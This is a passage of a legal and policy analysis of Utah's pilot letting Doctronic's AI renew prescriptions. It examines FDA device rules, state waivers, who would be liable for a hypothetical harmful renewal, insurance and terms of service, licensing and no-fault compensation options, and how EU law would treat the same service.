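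The exemption therefore depends on a human reviewer. In phase one, a physician receives the AI's recommendation and can question it, so Doctronic could at least argue that the exemption applies, though the argument is already weak because the AI also deals directly with patients and the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. In phase two, the prescription goes out before any physician reads it, and Doctronic loses its best claim to the exemption. A pharmacist, who is also a health professional, still reviews the prescription, but Doctronic does not have to send the pharmacist the AI's reasoning or the patient's answers.

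The FDA loosened its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. A recommendation to renew a prescription might qualify. However, a professional must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, so the change does not help a system that acts without a professional.

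Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the pilot, reports that Gerke, Cohen and Parikh concluded that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". A commentary from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the device rules fit generative AI badly. The rules suit a product whose performance regulators can measure on a finite set of tasks, whereas one generative model can interpret laboratory results, choose doses and counsel patients, which is closer to a practitioner's job. This mismatch is a good reason to write new rules, but it does not exempt Doctronic from the existing ones.

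The FDA has not intervened in the pilot. In January it declined to comment and told Politico that the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July the Associated Press reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to KSL.com's version of the AP story.

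Only the federal government can enforce the act, so patients and doctors cannot ask a court to stop the pilot for breaking it. But the FDA's inaction does not amount to permission. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually make the company comply. If the agency forced compliance after Doctronic had expanded to several states, many patients could lose the service at once.

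### The federal bill and state pharmacy rules

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill numbered H.R. 238, would recognise an AI as a prescribing practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and Modern Action still listed the bill as in committee that August.

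The bill would require more than Utah does. Doctronic's AI does not appear to have gone through FDA review, so it would not qualify if the bill passed now. The bill also lends some support to Gerke's reading, since its sponsor evidently thought existing law did not clearly let an AI prescribe.

State legislatures and pharmacy boards wrote most of their rules for prescriptions issued by people. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* lists questions that these rules leave open. Does the legal definition of a prescriber exclude AI? How does a pharmacist's own duty to question a prescription apply when an AI made the decision? Should a pharmacy in another state accept an AI renewal if the patient asks to transfer it? Utah's waiver doesn't cover a pharmacist in Idaho, who might reasonably refuse. Quarles also expects that some states may respond by requiring a live, licensed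 prescriber. Patients who travel or move could then have renewals that are valid only in Utah.

### What Utah waived and what it kept

Schedule A of Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the waivers. The licensing laws stay the same, but the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain provisions as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

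| Affected party | What Utah waived | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Action against unlicensed practice, for AI renewals only; the duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to her | Action over anything the agreement does not authorise; most telehealth duties |
| The physician named on a renewal | Discipline for relying on the AI, if the physician does nothing except serve as the named prescriber | Discipline for other conduct, and lawsuits |
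| The pharmacist | Nothing | The usual duty to review the prescription |
| The patient | Nothing | Every legal remedy against Doctronic, and the laws on privacy, data security and disclosure |

The named physician's protection applies only if the physician "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider", so a physician who took a pharmacist's call about a renewal could lose it. Doctronic can have a different physician answer the calls, but the clause still gives the physician named on the prescription a reason to stay out of the case. The agreement also cites the law on physicians' unprofessional conduct under title 59 of the Utah Code, which deals with taxes, instead of title 58. The attached link leads to the right section, so a court would probably treat this as a typing error.

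The newer agreements waive more legal requirements. According to Holland & Knight, August AI's waiver covers the pharmacy statutes as well as the medical, nursing and telehealth ones. The pilot still includes pharmacist review.

Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies and their staff from any claims over the pilot. This protects Utah's taxpayers but does not help an injured patient. The agreement requires the company to have the "financial resources" to use its AI responsibly, but sets no minimum amount of insurance. It preserves the patient's existing legal remedies without adding new ones, so she must fit her claim to laws written for doctors and manufacturers.

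### One harmful renewal

Suppose the pilot has reached phase two and the lisinopril patient asks for a renewal. She tells the AI that her cardiologist has prescribed spironolactone. Her chart contains a high potassium result, which the AI cannot access. The AI renews the lisinopril for 90 days, and the pharmacy supplies the tablets before a physician reviews the case a few days later and agrees with the renewal. Three weeks later her potassium is high enough to disturb her heartbeat, and she spends a week in hospital.

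To recover damages, an injured patient must show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. That person or company must also be able to pay. Jaiswal and colleagues' article in JAMA Internal Medicine, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, lists five parties in the chain: the developer, a physician it has contracted, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

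Doctronic is the obvious defendant, since it designed the AI, wrote the protocol and collected the fee. An injured patient could claim malpractice, arguing that the renewal fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician, or product liability, arguing that the software was defective. Neither claim is certain to succeed. Michelle Mello, in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not worked out how responsibility applies here, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". American courts have often treated software as a service, which product-liability law does not cover, but that may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed.

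Doctronic could also defend against a malpractice claim by arguing that its AI did no worse than a covering doctor. Malpractice law generally compares a clinician with others doing the same work, and Utah's AI office has pointed out that covering doctors often renew medicines without studying the chart. The patient's best answer is that she mentioned the spironolactone, and a careful clinician who knew about both drugs would have asked for a potassium result, with or without the chart.

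To prove this, she needs a record of her conversation and of how the AI reached its decision. Doctronic must log every decision, but under the waiver it need not give her a medical record. It has also promised to store no more patient data than continuity of care and quality assurance require, so she should ask for the log quickly. If the company has updated the model since her renewal, the log also needs to show which version made the decision. Doctronic could still dispute the cause of her injury by arguing that her own doctor would have continued both drugs.

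### Doctronic's terms and its insurance

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI, and Medical Economics reports that the policy explicitly covers it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Neither report gives the coverage limit or the exclusions, so the policy might be enough to compensate one injured patient but not hundreds harmed by the same fault.

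The company's terms of service could prevent the patient from benefiting from the policy. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several of them:

| Doctronic's terms | What the state proposed |
|---|---|
| The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Delete the clause and put nothing in its place |
| The service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete this for AI renewals |
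| Damages on each claim are limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Do not apply the limit to AI renewals |

At $4 a renewal, the patient would have to buy more than 50 renewals in six months to pay over $200 in fees. The office reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It also wanted several related disclaimers changed.

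It is unclear whether Doctronic made the changes. Jaiswal and colleagues' article, published on 31 August, still described terms that denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, but the researchers may have read the terms before a revision. The memorandum does not mention the arbitration clause, which would normally keep a dispute out of open court and stop injured patients from suing together. The bar on suing together matters for an AI because a single fault can injure many people in the same way.

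The terms also undermine the insurance, because a liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the malpractice waiver were valid, Doctronic would owe the patient little or nothing, and its insurer would have little to pay. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care because patients have little bargaining power, so the patient might defeat it. But few lawyers would take a complicated case if they first had to overturn a $200 limit. The state's proposed deletions would therefore help patients more than a larger policy would.

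The later agreements may be better. The state told FOX 13 News in October that August AI's pilot has clearer liability provisions.

### The physician, the pharmacy, the state and the patient

The physician named on the renewal usually has insurance, but the patient may struggle to show that this physician owed her a duty, because malpractice claims normally depend on a treatment relationship and the physician may never have heard of her. The state's waiver protects the physician from discipline but not from a lawsuit. The patient's claim would be stronger against the physician who reviewed her case afterwards, because that physician saw both drugs and had a chance to warn her. It would be stronger still in phase one, because a physician would have approved the renewal before it took effect.

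The pharmacy may be the easiest to sue. It has a legal duty to review the prescription, records of what it supplied and, in most cases, good insurance. If its patient profile listed spironolactone, the patient can argue that the pharmacist should have noticed the interaction. Pharmacies have a traditional defence to some of these claims, because courts in many states, including Utah, have held that a pharmacist need not warn patients about a drug's general risks. The courts reason that the prescribing doctor has already weighed those risks for the patient, which makes much less sense when no doctor has reviewed the renewal. If courts stopped accepting this defence for AI renewals, removing the prescriber's check would increase the pharmacist's legal risk without giving them any more information. Some pharmacists might then refuse all AI renewals.

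A claim against the state would probably fail because Utah has kept its immunity from lawsuits over decisions to grant licences and approvals. The agreement requires Doctronic to cover any claim that immunity does not block.

In Utah each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the patient or her health insurer bears whatever the defendants do not pay. Suppose a jury values her injury at $200,000 and attributes 60% of the fault to Doctronic, 30% to the pharmacy and 10% to the reviewing physician. If the $200 limit held, she would receive $60,000 from the pharmacy, $20,000 from the physician and $200 from Doctronic, leaving $119,800 unpaid. If she had forgotten to mention the spironolactone, the jury could also assign some of the fault to her, and she would receive nothing if her share reached half.

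Consumer-protection law might help with some claims. A 2025 Utah law confirms that companies are liable for consumer-protection violations that involve AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If Doctronic misled a patient about whether a physician would check her renewal, it could not avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, but an honest clinical mistake is not a deceptive sales practice.

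### Keeping a physician responsible

Medical associations want a physician to remain answerable for each prescription. The American College of Physicians urged Utah's licensing board to defend physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, believes that AI should not practise medicine alone. According to HealthDay, he told the Los Angeles Times that if it does, it must meet very high standards, and he doubts that it can. The consumer group Public Citizen similarly argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that AI should not independently carry out acts of medical practice "absent clear physician accountability". The group objects that doctors remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent responsibility.

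The Federation of State Medical Boards took much the same position in 2024, recommending that boards hold doctors responsible for how they use AI. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites the guidance's call to collaborate on AI but leaves out this recommendation.

Holding physicians responsible has the advantage that the boards, insurers and case law already exist. It works well while a physician approves every renewal. But a physician who reviews only one renewal in ten becomes responsible for nine decisions that nobody asked them to make. HealthDay reports that Nolla's acne prescriptions already carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. The named clinician gives the patient someone to blame but cannot prevent the next error. Physician responsibility is therefore an argument for keeping a human in the loop, and its supporters have to accept that this takes physicians' time.

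Pharmacy organisations also want a professional to keep control, although the Pharmacists' Defence Association's "Professional-in-the-Loop" policy and the British regulator's statement on professional judgement concern dispensing, not renewal. Pharmacists in Utah have had mixed reactions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that some told the state the service was convenient when a patient's prescription needed reauthorising.

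### Licensing the AI

If an AI does a practitioner's job, the state could license it as one. Eric Bressman said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years and pass many tests before they practise. The Cicero Institute supports such licences. Doctronic has discussed expansion with officials in several states, and according to Becker's Hospital Review, its founders are also considering a national route that would avoid seeking permission state by state.

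A licence could specify which medicines the system may handle and require an independent examination, a supervised period and insurance. A regulator could also suspend the licence. Utah's three phases already resemble a supervised apprenticeship, although the company employs or contracts the supervising physicians.

The comparison with a doctor has limits. Passing an examination is good evidence of a doctor's competence because people who can pass it usually have common sense and basic knowledge that it doesn't test. An AI can pass the same examination and still treat a failed record search as if it had found no problems. A company can also replace its model overnight, so the licence would have to apply to a particular version. Finally, suspending one doctor inconveniences that doctor's patients, but suspending a widely used AI would cut off every patient who depended on it, and a board might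 hesitate to act for that reason.

A licence also pays nobody. An injured patient would still need a claim against a company with money or insurance.

### Making the developer pay

The developer controls the model, the questions patients are asked and the records the model uses, so it is best able to prevent future injuries. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to do so. The law could require the patient to prove negligence, or it could impose *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

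Strict liability makes the patient's case easier, but it could favour a more dangerous service. Suppose an AI seriously injures 4 patients per 100,000 renewals and hurried doctors injure 6. If the AI company had to pay for all 4 injuries while doctors paid only for the 2 in which a patient could prove negligence, the AI company would pay for more injuries despite causing fewer. Applying a negligence rule to both would treat them alike, but the patient may be unable to prove what happened inside the model.

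As a middle course, the law could presume that the company was at fault unless its records showed otherwise, which would give the company a strong reason to keep complete logs. This rule seems to fit Utah's later phases best, because when no physician has examined a renewal, those logs are the patient's only record of how the decision was made. The rule would also require the state to end its waiver of the duty to keep and provide a medical record.

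FDA approval could protect developers from some lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that patients cannot bring many state-law claims over a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. If a renewal AI went through that review, patients would gain better evidence of its safety before release but might lose the right to sue over its design.

### Compensation without fault

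A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without requiring them to prove who was to blame. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries this way, using money that comes mainly from a small tax on each dose. New Zealand does the same for injuries from medical treatment in general.

A levy on each renewal could pay for such a fund. If 4 patients in 100,000 suffered a serious injury and the average payment was $100,000, the levy would have to be $4, as much as Doctronic charges for the whole service. At one injury per 100,000, it would be $1. Doctronic has far too few results to show which injury rate is closer to the true one. Insurers face the same uncertainty when they set premiums.

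The fund would spare patients from having to prove negligence, but there could still be disputes over whether the AI's renewal caused the harm. A woman with high potassium, for example, might have become ill even if a doctor had renewed her lisinopril. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so the levy should rise with a company's injury record. Doctronic's agreement with Utah has no terms on restitution to users, but JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that the state's sandbox agreements may include them. Utah could therefore try a small version of the fund without a new law.

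### How the European Union would treat the same service

European law also assumes a human prescriber. The EU's directive on medicines defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and each country decides which professionals qualify. A company that wanted to start a service like Doctronic's would therefore need a change in national law, and the support of a single sympathetic regulator would not be enough. Under the EU's medical-device rules, an outside body would probably also have to certify the software before patients used it. Those rules require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company, a level of detail that Utah's agreement lacks.

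The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Its developer must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The act does not require a person to approve every decision, so a renewal service with a human on the loop might comply if that person could intervene in time. Reviewing a monthly sample of renewals would be much harder to defend, because patients would have taken most of their tablets before anyone looked.

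These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. Manufacturers complained that they faced two overlapping sets of rules. But if devices were moved without equivalent duties being added to the device rules, patients would lose the act's clearest protection against unsupervised decisions.

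EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company can make such decisions with a patient's explicit consent, but the patient can still demand that a person intervene. This protection is more helpful to patients whose renewals the AI refuses than to patients whose renewals it wrongly approves, who have no reason to object until they fall ill.

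The new Product Liability Directive makes a larger difference to the injured patient. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software and AI. Liability is strict, so she need not prove negligence. She must show that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Several of the obstacles she would meet in Utah become smaller:

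| Obstacle | Utah | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software counts as a product | Unsettled | It does |
| Access to the AI's records | No duty to give her a medical record; she may need a legal order | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible |
| Refusal to hand over evidence | Depends on the court or arbitrator | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| Technical complexity | She must still prove her case | The court can presume a defect or its causal link if proof is excessively difficult and her claim is likely |
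| Contract terms that limit damages | A court may or may not enforce them | Invalid against an injured person |

She could still lose under the directive. Doctronic could argue that an AI working from a fill record was as safe as the public was entitled to expect, particularly if the regulator had approved that design. In most EU countries, the company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak, because doctors have known for decades that lisinopril and spironolactone can raise potassium. The directive covers products, not medical services, so a doctor who negligently approved the renewal would be liable under national malpractice law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, so each country still sets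 its own rules on that.
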